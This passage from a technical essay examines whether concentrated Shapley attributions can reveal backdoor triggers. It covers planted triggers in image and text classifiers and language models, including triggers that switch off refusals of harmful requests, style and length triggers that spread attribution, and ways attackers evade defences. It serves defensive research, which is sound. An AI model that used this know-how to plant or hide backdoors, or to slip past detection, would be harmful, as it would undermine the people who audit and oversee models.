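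They state that their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or from correlations between features. If benign traffic in the training data had happened to come from machines with a time-to-live of 66, the model could have learned the same rule and produced the same separate cluster. Khaddaj and colleagues found the same limitation for images.

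## Clean inputs with concentrated attributions

Even without a backdoor, many predictions depend on as little of the input as the time-to-live rule did. This can happen because the task depends on only a few features, because the training data contain an accidental shortcut, because the model reacts to small fragments of its input, or because the training method makes the model sparse.

Clean inputs with concentrated attributions cause missed triggers if the calibration set includes them, and extra false alarms if they appear only after calibration. A threshold at the first percentile of clean scores keeps false alarms near 1%, however concentrated those scores are. But if 2% of clean inputs have an effective number of features below 2, the threshold is also below 2 and misses the four-feature trigger from the override game, which scores 5.7.

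### Tasks that a few features decide

Whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA depends largely on a short pattern of letters called a motif. In *What made you do this?*, Carter and colleagues examined networks trained on 422 datasets, each recording which DNA sequences a particular gene-regulating protein binds to. For sequences with high predicted binding, they searched for the smallest group of letters that preserved the prediction, then compared it with the known motif. These groups matched the motifs significantly better than the explanations from other methods did. Here, a prediction that depends on only a few letters indicates that the network has learned the motif, so a test that treats such dependence as suspicious would flag some of the network's best predictions.

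Sentiment can also depend on a word or two. The same researchers compared two networks that rate the aroma of beers from written reviews. In one, a convolutional network, "delicious" or "very nice" was enough for a positive rating. The other, which reads the words in order, more often needed combinations such as "complex" with "aroma". Both networks had the same task, so the number of deciding words also depends on the model.

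These are sufficient subsets, not Shapley values. But Wang and Jia's deletion test, which uses estimated Shapley values, also changed the label of about a third of clean film-review sentences.

In a table, one diagnostic value can decide everything, and the concentration test can then fail completely. Suppose a model labels a patient diabetic if a blood-sugar reading exceeds a cut-off, and ignores the other 49 columns. The reading receives all the attribution for every clean patient, so the effective number is always 1. Now an attacker plants a rule that a certain clinic code forces the label "healthy". Take a diabetic patient with that code, let v be the probability of "healthy", and suppose that half of the background patients are diabetic and none has the code:

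| Features present | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Blood sugar | 0 |
| Clinic code | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The code gets a Shapley value of 0.75 and the blood-sugar reading gets −0.25. This gives an effective number of 1.6, so the poisoned record's attributions are less concentrated than those of every clean record. A healthy patient with the code has an effective number of 2, because the code and the reading get 0.25 each. The AUROC on this model is 0, although the trigger is a single feature that always works.

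### Accidental shortcuts

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a cancer classifier that did well on its benchmark by detecting the rulers that dermatologists had placed in pictures when they already suspected cancer. The paper also cites Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found image networks relying on source tags, which show where a photograph came from. Like the yellow square on the stop sign, a ruler or a source tag is small and unrelated to the object but predicts the label in training.

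Huang and colleagues searched for such shortcuts with Cognitive Distillation, their method for learning the smallest mask that preserves a model's output. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes, and trained one classifier per attribute on top of a shared network. For each classifier i, they selected the 0.5% of training faces with the smallest masks. Then they checked which other attributes were unusually common or rare among those faces, using the score

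s(j, i) = (Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼ) / max(Pⱼ, 1 − Pⱼ),

where Pⱼ is the share of all faces with attribute j and Pᵢⱼ is its share among the selected faces. If 15% of all faces had blond hair but 90% of the selected ones did, the score would be 0.75/0.85, or 0.88.

For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup had the highest scores, a bias that earlier studies had identified in CelebA. Brown and black hair had negative scores, but this adds little information, because a group of mostly blond faces has few faces with other hair colours. Across all the attributes, the links with absolute scores above 0.8 included several that resemble stereotypes, such as one between makeup and arched eyebrows.

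A detector based on mask size with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have flagged exactly the faces that Huang and colleagues selected, all of them falsely, since nobody had planted a trigger in these photographs. The false alarms would also have fallen mainly on certain kinds of people, which can't be seen from the overall rate.

The score shows which attributes are common among faces with small masks, but it does not show that the classifier used the hair or the makeup. A third attribute that often accompanies both could produce the same score.

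### Confident predictions from fragments

Some small sufficient subsets look meaningless to people. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence for a class in such parts of an image. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 32 × 32 pixels. Using the masking procedure from *What made you do this?*, they masked each image's pixels one at a time until 5% remained, or about 51 pixels. As a control, they kept a random 5%.

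| Network | Accuracy on full images | On the selected 5% | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people shown the same kind of fragments named the right class 19% of the time, compared with about 94% for full images.

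The match between the first two columns is partly a result of the procedure, which chooses pixels that preserve the original prediction. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on only the fragments. These reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on fragments of test images, compared with 50% to 54% for new networks trained on a random 5% of pixels. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that generalise. That is probably true in part, but the first network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, so the pixels' positions may encode its label, and a new network could learn that encoding.

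The results on ImageNet were similar. An Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels often lay near the border, away from the object. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened text inputs by input reduction, which repeatedly removes one of the words that matter least according to the gradient, as long as the prediction stays the same. They searched over several removal orders to look for the shortest remaining text. When they reduced a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on to the single word "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

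| Task | Average words left | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | 2.3 | 81 | 32 |
| Questions about a picture (VQA) | 2.3 | 76 | 41 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 1.5 | 76 | 28 |

The SNLI human scores are for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. People did not generally find the reduced texts more informative than the same number of words chosen at random.

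These figures exaggerate how few inputs the models depend on. Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the second sentence, and left the paragraph, picture or first sentence intact. If the words or pixels in those intact parts were also players, many of them might have large attributions. The remaining word may also have no effect on the prediction. A model that chooses among three labels must choose one even when the second sentence is empty, and if that default matches the original prediction, any word is "sufficient". The search for sufficient subsets in *What made you do this?* avoids this problem because it returns no subset when the fully masked input already reaches the threshold.

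Further training can also partly fix the problem. Feng and colleagues trained the models to be uncertain about reduced texts. The average length of a reduced SQuAD question then rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

### Small subsets with spread Shapley values

As with the redundant filter, a small sufficient subset does not imply concentrated Shapley values. Consider a CIFAR-10 image of 1,024 pixels and a model that outputs 1 if all 51 pixels of a special fragment are present or if at least half of all the pixels are, and 0 otherwise. The fragment is sufficient on its own. But when pixels are added in random order, half the image is almost always present before the fragment is complete, because the chance that all 51 pixels arrive in the first half is less than 1 in 2⁵¹. All pixels are therefore almost equally likely to tip the output, so each gets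 about 1/1,024 of the credit and the effective number is about 1,024. A search for small sufficient subsets finds the fragment, but the Shapley value averages over coalitions that almost never contain it.

Several separate fragments have a similar effect. If an image contains L non-overlapping groups of s pixels, and any one complete group is enough, the Ls pixels share the credit equally and the effective number is Ls. One group of 51 pixels gives an effective number of 51, while 20 such groups give 1,020. Carter and colleagues found evidence of this redundancy. A faster version of their search also found sufficient subsets in CIFAR-10 images, but in different places, mostly along the edges.

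Even the most concentrated case, a single group of 51 pixels, is more spread out than a 3 × 3 sticker whose nine pixels hold all the attribution. But if a backdoor needs all 64 pixels of an 8 × 8 sticker, the clean image could look more suspicious than the poisoned one.

Input reduction gives more direct evidence that the words sufficient for a prediction can differ from those with high attribution. Feng and colleagues report that the surviving words are generally not the ones that attribution methods rank highest. The rankings were also unstable. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of a single word that had been rated unimportant. They measured importance by gradients and by removing one word at a time, so the result may not apply to Shapley values, which average over many such removals.

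The choice of measure may also explain an apparent conflict between two studies of CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues describe the mask of a typical clean image as large and centred on the main object. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, has to preserve the scores of all ten classes and penalises scattered masks. Carter and colleagues needed only 51 scattered pixels, but they preserved only the confidence in one class and did not penalise scatter. Their result therefore shows that clean predictions can be preserved with very few pixels, but not that a concentration score would flag them.

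### Models that training makes sparse

A small decision tree can spread attribution over only a few features. A tree with three levels of splits has at most seven splits, so at most seven features can have nonzero Shapley values under a marginal value function. The effective number of features therefore cannot exceed 7, even if the table has 500 columns. A model that combines hundreds of trees may use every column, so a cut-off that works for one kind of model can be useless for the other.

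Training can also make a model sparse deliberately. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, which pushes many weights to zero. Adversarial training changes each training example in the most harmful way within a small limit, so that the model learns to withstand such changes. In simple models, this has a similar effect to an L1 penalty, although sparsity is not its aim.

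Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, explain the connection for a model with a single layer. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the model's margin be y(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d). If an adversary can change each feature by up to ε, the worst change lowers the margin by

ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

Training on the worst case therefore penalizes the absolute values of the weights. Let aᵢ be the average of y·xᵢ, which measures how strongly feature i is associated with the label. If feature i is independent of the others given the label, and its weight has the same sign as aᵢ, the expected training step shrinks that weight whenever |aᵢ| is below ε, so only features strongly associated with the label keep their weight. When v is the score before any conversion to a probability, the marginal Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ times xᵢ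 minus its average, that is, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), so a feature with zero weight is a null player.

The experiments measured the Gini index of the absolute attributions. The table gives the average rise in the index compared with ordinary training, followed by the loss of accuracy.

| Dataset | Attribution method | Adversarial training | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepSHAP | +0.06 / 0.8% | +0.007 / 0.4% |
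| Fashion-MNIST | DeepSHAP | +0.08 / 4.7% | +0.003 / 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | +0.081 / 0.57% | +0.022 / 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | Integrated gradients | +0.06 / 2.5% | +0.06 / 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | Integrated gradients | +0.17 / 0.9% | +0.15 / 0.1% |

The two DeepSHAP rows are the closest measurement of how training affects the concentration of Shapley values on clean inputs. The theory covers only the single-layer models in the last two rows, where both methods work about equally well. The L1 penalty did little on the image networks, so Chalasani and colleagues infer that sparse attributions in deep networks need not come from sparse weights.

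The size of the effect matters more for a defender. If some of the features share the attribution equally and the rest have none, a rise of 0.06 means that six fewer features in every hundred have any attribution. On Spambase, the drop is 17 in every hundred. Neither change would make a typical clean input look as if one or two features decided it. But a supplier who updates a model with adversarial training may shift the scores of all clean inputs, and a defender who keeps the old threshold would then get more false alarms than planned. Chalasani and colleagues did not study backdoors, so it is unclear whether attributions on poisoned inputs would shift by the same amount.

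Other training choices have the opposite effect. Carter and colleagues found that the sufficient subsets grew when they averaged several networks or randomly hid a fifth of the pixels. An adversarially trained network still overinterpreted, classifying images confidently from sparse fragments.

### Planted and natural features

The hats in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues showed that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature without further assumptions. They define a feature as any rule that gives a yes or no for each input, so "contains cat ears" and "contains a yellow square" are both features. A natural feature can also act like a trigger. In CIFAR-10, for instance, adding antlers to a picture of something else makes models more likely to classify it as a deer. Statistical methods can find corrupted data points, but only by assuming something about the uncorrupted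 ones, such as that they follow a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images, so a defender has no standard for treating the yellow square, but not the cat ears, as foreign.

The researchers then examine what existing defences rely on. Some rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the network's internal representation, and others rely on the trigger being small. An attacker who knows what a defence relies on can design an attack that violates that assumption, and the same objection applies to the concentration test.

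Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, they imagine training many models on random parts of the dataset. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with a given feature when the training set contains exactly k other examples with it. The strength is the gain from one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If p training examples contain the trigger and each model trains on a fraction α of the data, the assumption is that the trigger has greater strength at k = αp than any other feature that appears in p examples. Strength here resembles a marginal contribution in a cooperative game whose players are training examples, whereas the players in the concentration test are the features of one input.

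To test the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For seven attacks, estimated trigger strength separated poisoned from clean training examples with an AUROC of at least 0.97. For the eighth, which poisoned 5% of the images, the AUROC was 0.61. Each model was trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so many triggered images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was about zero. When the models were trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99.

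The failure exposes a gap in the argument for the assumption, because an effective backdoor guarantees that g rises steeply somewhere between 0 and p, but not at the k where the defender measures it. The AUROCs also come from a calculation that uses the known set of poisoned images, and they ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 when the algorithm had to find that set itself. Even so, removing the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of examples and retraining brought accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight cases, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

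A defender could instead assume that the trigger produces the most concentrated attributions. This takes much less computation to check, because it needs one model instead of 100,000, but concentration is less closely connected to what an attacker wants. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger, in their sense, would itself make a better trigger, so the defender has reason to flag it first. But a feature can have a concentrated attribution without making a good trigger. The strong word in the earlier review, with an attribution of 5, stood out only because the other words were nearly neutral. In a review whose other words add up to −8, the same word would not change the label. An attacker can also spread a trigger over many features without making it less effective.

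A defender can check the half of the assumption that concerns clean inputs, because measuring their concentration requires no knowledge of the attack. If the first percentile of the effective number is 40, a compact trigger can stand out. If it is 1.2, as it could be for the diabetes model, the defender knows before deployment that the test will be of little use.

### Ordinary instructions that act like triggers

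The problem is most general in language models that follow instructions. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, writing on the forum LessWrong, point out that such a model will answer in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". This short string controls the output whatever text follows it, as a backdoor trigger does. They argue that the number of such strings is practically endless, so a search for arbitrary backdoors will produce many false positives. In their view, a defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do.

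Their experiments show that even this knowledge may not be enough. They backdoored models so that a trigger stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, then tried a dictionary of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. For most models the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other strings. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. A standard prompt-optimisation method found strings that defeated the refusals, but it never found the planted trigger. These experiments measured how often each string worked, not its attribution.

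The override game gives a concentration score for the Spanish example. Let v be the probability of a Spanish answer, and suppose that both words of the instruction are necessary and the 200 words after it have no influence. Each word of the instruction then gets half of the credit, so the effective number is 2. A two-word trigger that forced a Spanish answer would get the same score.

Choosing v to match the attacker's aim can reduce the problem. If v is the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, an instruction to answer in Spanish should get little credit, while a trigger that switches off refusals should get a lot. Knowing the aim matters less for a classifier, because the possible aims are limited to its labels, and the detector built by Das and colleagues removed most word triggers without knowing the target label.

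Hughes and colleagues also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. That is a serious obstacle to inspecting a model in advance, but not to testing individual inputs, because the test examines the poisoned input with the trigger in it. Only their point about false positives applies here.

### What a false alarm is worth to an auditor

An alarm on an accidental shortcut is a false positive for a defender looking for attackers, but it may be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model can be trusted. Huang and colleagues recommend examining the images with the smallest masks even when a dataset contains no poison, because those images may reveal a bias.

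Carter and colleagues provide some support for this. On CIFAR-10, the sufficient subsets of misclassified images were consistently smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Lower confidence can't explain the difference, because the networks had lower confidence on the misclassified images, which should have made those subsets larger. A prediction that needs unusually few pixels may therefore be worth checking, whether or not anyone tampered with the model.

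This changes what counts as a good detector. In the earlier example, with one poisoned input in 1,000 and a 5% false positive rate, only 1.9% of alarms came from poisoned inputs. If a fifth of the false alarms expose a shortcut worth fixing, 21% of all alarms are useful to the auditor. The auditor would also need to inspect far fewer images than the detector flags, since hundreds of images containing the same ruler reveal only one fault.

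An alarm is evidence of an attack only to the extent that backdoored models produce such alarms more often than other models do. Suppose 1% of supplied models have a backdoor, and an auditor would find a small feature that controls the output in 90% of those models and in 30% of the rest. Finding such a feature would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 3%.

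## Poisoned inputs with spread attributions

The concentration test misses a trigger whose effect is spread over much of the input, and an attacker may sacrifice little effectiveness by using one. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three language models, using a rare word, a natural phrase or a syntactic style as the trigger. When the poisoned examples had false labels, the style triggers had attack success rates of 90% to 100% across three datasets, at least as high as the 61% to 100% for rare words.

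### Triggers that no single word carries

A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as archaic English. If a review contains 30 archaic words and any ten of them activate the backdoor, the words have equal Shapley values, as the pixels of a redundant filter do, and the effective number of features is 30. The clean review with one strong word scored 1.9, so it would look far more suspicious under this test.

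A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, such as an opening conditional clause. It may still produce concentrated attributions, because the model can learn to rely on the word "if" and ignore the rest of the structure. Triggers based on meaning may also produce concentrated attributions. If the backdoor responds to texts about a certain company, the company's name may receive nearly all the attribution in one text, while in another the attribution is spread across a dozen words that convey the topic.

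Length is the extreme case. Suppose a backdoor activates on texts of at least 90 tokens, and the input has 100. The attributions then depend on what the defender does with absent tokens:

- If the program deletes them, a coalition activates the backdoor when it has at least 90 members. All 100 tokens are interchangeable, so each gets 1% of the credit and the effective number is 100, the highest possible.
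- If the program replaces them with filler, every coalition produces a text of 100 tokens. The backdoor is active even in the empty coalition, so every token is a null player, like the black sticker on a black background.

A defender who suspected that text length was the trigger could shorten the text and see whether the prediction changes, but would have no reason to suspect length from the attributions.

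In *MetaBackdoor*, integrated gradients concentrated on the word trigger "cf", but no single word dominated for the length trigger. Attribution was higher around and after the point where the text crossed the length threshold. The researchers treat this as a qualitative diagnostic and caution that attribution is only correlational, so it does not establish what activates the backdoor. They show one text per trigger and give no concentration scores.

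Integrated gradients are also awkward for measuring a length trigger, because the path from the baseline to the input normally keeps the number of tokens fixed. If length alone decided the output, the attributions would sum to zero.

Images have similar triggers, such as the filters and smooth patterns that Kiourti and colleagues almost always missed when they used only pixels. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger showed in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that a party who controls training can also make a model's explanations misleading. Spread attributions therefore don't rule out a compact trigger either.

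### Neurons as the players

One proposed remedy is to look for concentration inside the model, where even a trigger that alters the whole image, such as a filter, may affect only a few neurons. *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) presents ShapPruning, which finds and removes these neurons. It treats the network's neurons as players and defines a coalition's value as the attack success rate when only the neurons in that coalition remain.

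The attack success rate suits this purpose better than a single prediction. The rate is the average of a yes-or-no result over many triggered images, so by the additivity axiom, a neuron's Shapley value for the rate is the average of its values for the individual images. Suppose one neuron responds to the trigger and has a value of 0.2 on each of 100 images. Another responds to a tree in one of them and has a value of 0.2 on that image and zero on the rest. Their values for the attack success rate are 0.2 and 0.002.

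The drawback is that the defender needs triggered images, so ShapPruning must first reconstruct a trigger. For each possible label, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign that label to clean images. If one label needs an unusually small pattern, ShapPruning treats that label as the attacker's target. It therefore looks for the responsible neurons only after concluding that the model has a backdoor, and the number of those neurons doesn't show whether a particular input is poisoned.

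Guan and colleagues gave the defender one clean image per class. After pruning and some further training on those images, the results included:

| Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured square, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Different pattern for each image, MNIST | 99.4% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Slight warping of the image, road signs | 98.1% | 0.9% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
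| Coloured square, ResNet-18, road signs | 100% | 0.5% | 95.2% | 92.3% |

According to the study, under 1% of the neurons are infected. An older method that prunes the neurons least active on clean images had to remove about 25%. The result for the warping trigger is the most encouraging for the remedy, because that trigger has no obvious small group of pixels to find.

However, a backdoor that a defender can stop by removing a few neurons can still have spread-out Shapley values. If a backdoor needs all of 100 neurons to work, they share the credit equally, as with the all-parts trigger, but removing any one of them stops it. The 1% figure therefore measures how much the defender had to remove, not how unevenly the neurons share the credit.

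ShapPruning's estimates also depart from the Shapley formula. The program removes neurons one at a time, in a series of different orders, and stops recording contributions in each order once the attack success rate falls below a threshold such as 20%. After the first 30 orders, it tends to remove the most suspicious neurons first. The averages therefore mostly describe nearly complete networks, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to coalitions of every size. These departures matter less for finding the top neurons. Of the 50 ranked highest after 50 orders, 46 were among the top 70 in a slower estimate from 5,000 random orders.

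### Attention heads

In language models, the attention heads can also be the players. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible for three kinds of backdoor in two seven-billion-parameter models. One changed a news label, one produced a fixed refusal, and one made the model comply with harmful requests. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 under the title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*.

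The researchers first averaged each head's output over poisoned inputs. They then ran the model on clean inputs, replaced one head's output with its poisoned average, and measured how much more likely the attacker's text became. In game-theoretic terms, this measures v(i) − v(∅), the value of adding one head to an otherwise clean run. This is not a Shapley value, and it would miss heads that have an effect only in combination with others.

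Finally, they set the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered inputs. The paper's headline is that removing about 3% of the heads cuts the attack success rate by over 90%. The full results for 32 heads, roughly 3% of the total, are more mixed:

| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 32 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Changed label | 100% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% |
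| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Changed label | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% |

Only two of the six settings reached a 90% reduction, both in Llama-2. Removing one to eight heads usually had little effect, and the paper concludes that a larger group has to act together. Either these backdoors use more heads than the single-head score identifies, or the remaining heads can take over the role of those removed.

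A second intervention worked better. The researchers added up the average poisoned outputs of the top 32 heads and subtracted the sum from the model's internal state at one layer. This cut the fixed-refusal backdoor's success rate from 100% to 4.7% in Llama-2 and to 25% in Qwen2.5.

An independent replication casts doubt on what these percentages mean. The fixed-refusal backdoor counts as successful only if the model prints one exact sentence, which begins "I am sorry". With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, the replication's success rate was 65% by that standard, but many of the outputs counted as failures began "We are sorry" instead. Counting every refusal raised the rate to about 99%, so removing the heads had mostly changed the wording.

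The replication also measured how far the subtraction restored the model's normal share of good answers. By that measure, the improvement was 46% in Llama-2 and 28% in Qwen2.5, rather than the 95% and 75% implied by the attack success rate. Removing heads also worsened answers to clean prompts, starting with the second head in Qwen2.5. A language model graded the answers and was right on about 95% of a hand-checked sample of 280.

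This replication covers only the fixed-refusal backdoor, whose reduction in the original table was below 90%. The two strongest results are still valid measurements of attack success, but they don't show that the models went back to answering well. The dispute also matters for any attribution based on attack success, because if v counts only one exact sentence, a head that changes "I" to "We" can receive as much credit as a head that activates the refusal.

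### Features that detect and features that control

Single neurons and heads often serve several purposes, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. Like crosscoder features, these features are patterns inside the model, not parts of the input.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with harmless backdoors. A fixed sequence of three words makes these models continue an English prompt in French or German. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of pretraining text. They then removed those features on triggered prompts and activated them on clean ones.

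In a middle layer of the eight-billion-parameter model, features in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results) all identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Their effects on behaviour differed greatly. In one run, an attention feature identified the French trigger perfectly, but the run's features produced French on at most 1% of clean prompts, and removing them did not suppress the triggered French at all. In the best residual-stream run, removing the selected features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and activating one of them on clean prompts produced French 89% of the time.

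A feature that detects the trigger without controlling the output is still useful for a test that only has to flag inputs. But it is misleading for a defender who wants to explain or repair the model, because a strong signal in one place may be only a by-product of the trigger. With the German trigger, removing residual-stream features cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but activating features from the same kind of autoencoder did not produce German on clean prompts.

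These results are weak evidence of how concentrated the backdoor is, because training forces a sparse autoencoder to use few features. The strongest French result came from an autoencoder set to use about one active feature per token. The researchers enriched its training data with triggered examples, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot do. When they trained autoencoders without any trigger text, some destroyed the backdoor signal. With the model's activity passed through these autoencoders, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and German 0% of the time, before the researchers had removed any features.

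### Where the trigger meets the poisoned weights

Zeng and colleagues asked how much of a backdoor's effect requires both the trigger and the poisoned model. They compared a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger in the input. For each combination they measured the margin of the attacker's label over the original one. The interaction is the part of the total change that neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights produce alone. For a news classifier trained on falsely labelled examples, the changes were:

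| Trigger | Total | Trigger alone | Poisoned weights alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 27.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Phrase | 18.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Style | 15.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 |

The interaction accounts for at least 86.6% of each total. We can also read each row as a game with two players, the trigger and the poisoned weights. The Shapley value gives each player its individual effect plus half of the interaction, so for the style trigger they get 7.15 and 8.25. As Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, a large interaction is nearly what "backdoor" means. A defender usually can't measure it, because they have only the suspect model and no clean counterpart.

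The study's more informative result came from taking the 60 sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to the change in margin and sorting them by when they were active. Interaction features were strongly active only when the poisoned model received the trigger. Mixed features had no clear pattern and were typically also involved in normal processing.

| Trigger | False labels: interaction | False labels: mixed | Correct labels: interaction | Correct labels: mixed |
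|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 35 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Phrase | 27 | 9 | 12 | 25 |
| Style | 29 | 13 | 16 | 23 |

With false labels, the style trigger had about as many interaction features as the phrase trigger. This supports the idea that a trigger spread over the whole text can still have a distinct signature inside the model. But the researchers chose 60 features in every case, so the counts show the kinds of features involved and don't measure how concentrated the effect was.

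Attacks that keep the correct labels are harder to isolate because more of their top features also serve normal predictions. Zeng and colleagues found a matching pattern when they tested two existing defences that assume the backdoor sits in separable components. In one of the three models, the defences reduced average attack success to about 16% and 17% when the poisoned examples had false labels, but left it near 90% when the labels were correct. A test that looks for a few dominant internal features would probably have the same weakness.

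The researchers then tried a repair that assumes no knowledge of the trigger. They compared suspicious inputs with a small clean set, selected the features that differed most, and reset them to their values in the original pretrained model. For a style trigger in the news classifier, attack success fell from 98.8% to 3.9%, while accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.6%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported the setting with the lowest attack success among those that reduced accuracy only slightly, and a defender without triggered examples could not choose the setting that way.

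### Ordinary behaviour also depends on few components

A backdoor's concentration in 1% of the neurons or 3% of the heads is suspicious only if ordinary behaviour depends on a larger share of the model. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) give a reason to doubt that it does in *Neuron Shapley*. They estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier without a planted backdoor, using overall accuracy as the value function and removing a filter by fixing its output at its average.

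| Filters removed | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| 20 at random | No change |

The top 20 filters are about 0.12% of the total, a smaller share than the 1% of neurons in ShapPruning. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks and removed units in different ways. Still, a defender who treated dependence on under 1% of the units as a sign of tampering would also flag this network.

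*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between a backdoor and an ordinary trained behaviour. Its experiments traced a backdoor to 0.42% of the model's components, and the refusal of harmful requests to 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. The backdoor is smaller by these figures, but refusal is also confined to a small part of the model. The percentages refer to different sets of components, so the difference between them can't serve as a threshold.

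A backdoor may even use the same components as normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) finds that in the Gaperon models, both the trigger and the ordinary choice of output language depend on small groups of attention heads. The overlap between the groups, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two groups combined, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. For two groups of 20 heads, that would be about six to twelve shared heads. Such a backdoor has no separate circuit that would stand out by its size.

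The experiments in *LLM Forensics* also support this. Even an autoencoder trained without trigger text had a feature that produced French output for 91% of clean English prompts, and a feature from another autoencoder produced German 93% of the time. A single internal feature can therefore control the output language without representing the trigger.

The controls in the backdoor studies mostly don't compare how concentrated the backdoor and an ordinary behaviour are. In the attention-head study, the researchers built vectors from ten random groups of 32 heads. Subtracting these lowered average attack success by no more than about ten percentage points, so the selected heads do matter for the backdoor. But this control applies to subtracting vectors, not removing heads, and it doesn't show how many heads an ordinary behaviour needs. Two other controls don't make the comparison either. Antoun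 and colleagues' translation prompts exclude features that respond to any request for French, and Zeng and colleagues' clean model separates the trigger's normal effect from the effect of poisoning.

A more direct control would be to apply the ShapPruning procedure twice to the same network, once with attack success as the value and once with accuracy on a single ordinary class. If both behaviours depended on about 1% of the neurons, that small share would not be evidence of a backdoor.

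Concentration may not be the best internal signal. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that a backdoored model's attention heads become unusually similar when the trigger is present. This suggests a change across many heads, which a score designed to find a few dominant heads could miss.

A defender who screens inputs one at a time would also have to compute the internal attributions for every input. For a network the size of Inception-v3, one random order of the filters takes about 17,000 evaluations, and 50 orders take about 860,000. Kiourti and colleagues avoided these evaluations by using DeepSHAP on the outputs of internal layers, but their detector then raised many more false alarms than it did with pixels alone.

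## Checking whether a concentrated coalition is a trigger

A high concentration score flags an input and a small coalition of features. It doesn't show whether those features would also determine the output in other inputs, as a trigger would. Since most alarms will be false when poisoned inputs are rare, a defender can use the score as a first filter and then run a slower check on the flagged inputs.

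### The transplant test

The most direct check is to move the suspicious features somewhere else:

1. Take the features with the highest attributions on the flagged input.
2. Choose clean inputs to which the model gives other labels.
3. Copy the features into each clean input, leaving the rest unchanged.
4. Count how many inputs change to the flagged input's label.

In a table, copying means overwriting a few columns, such as setting the highest time-to-live to 66 in a sample of malicious network flows.

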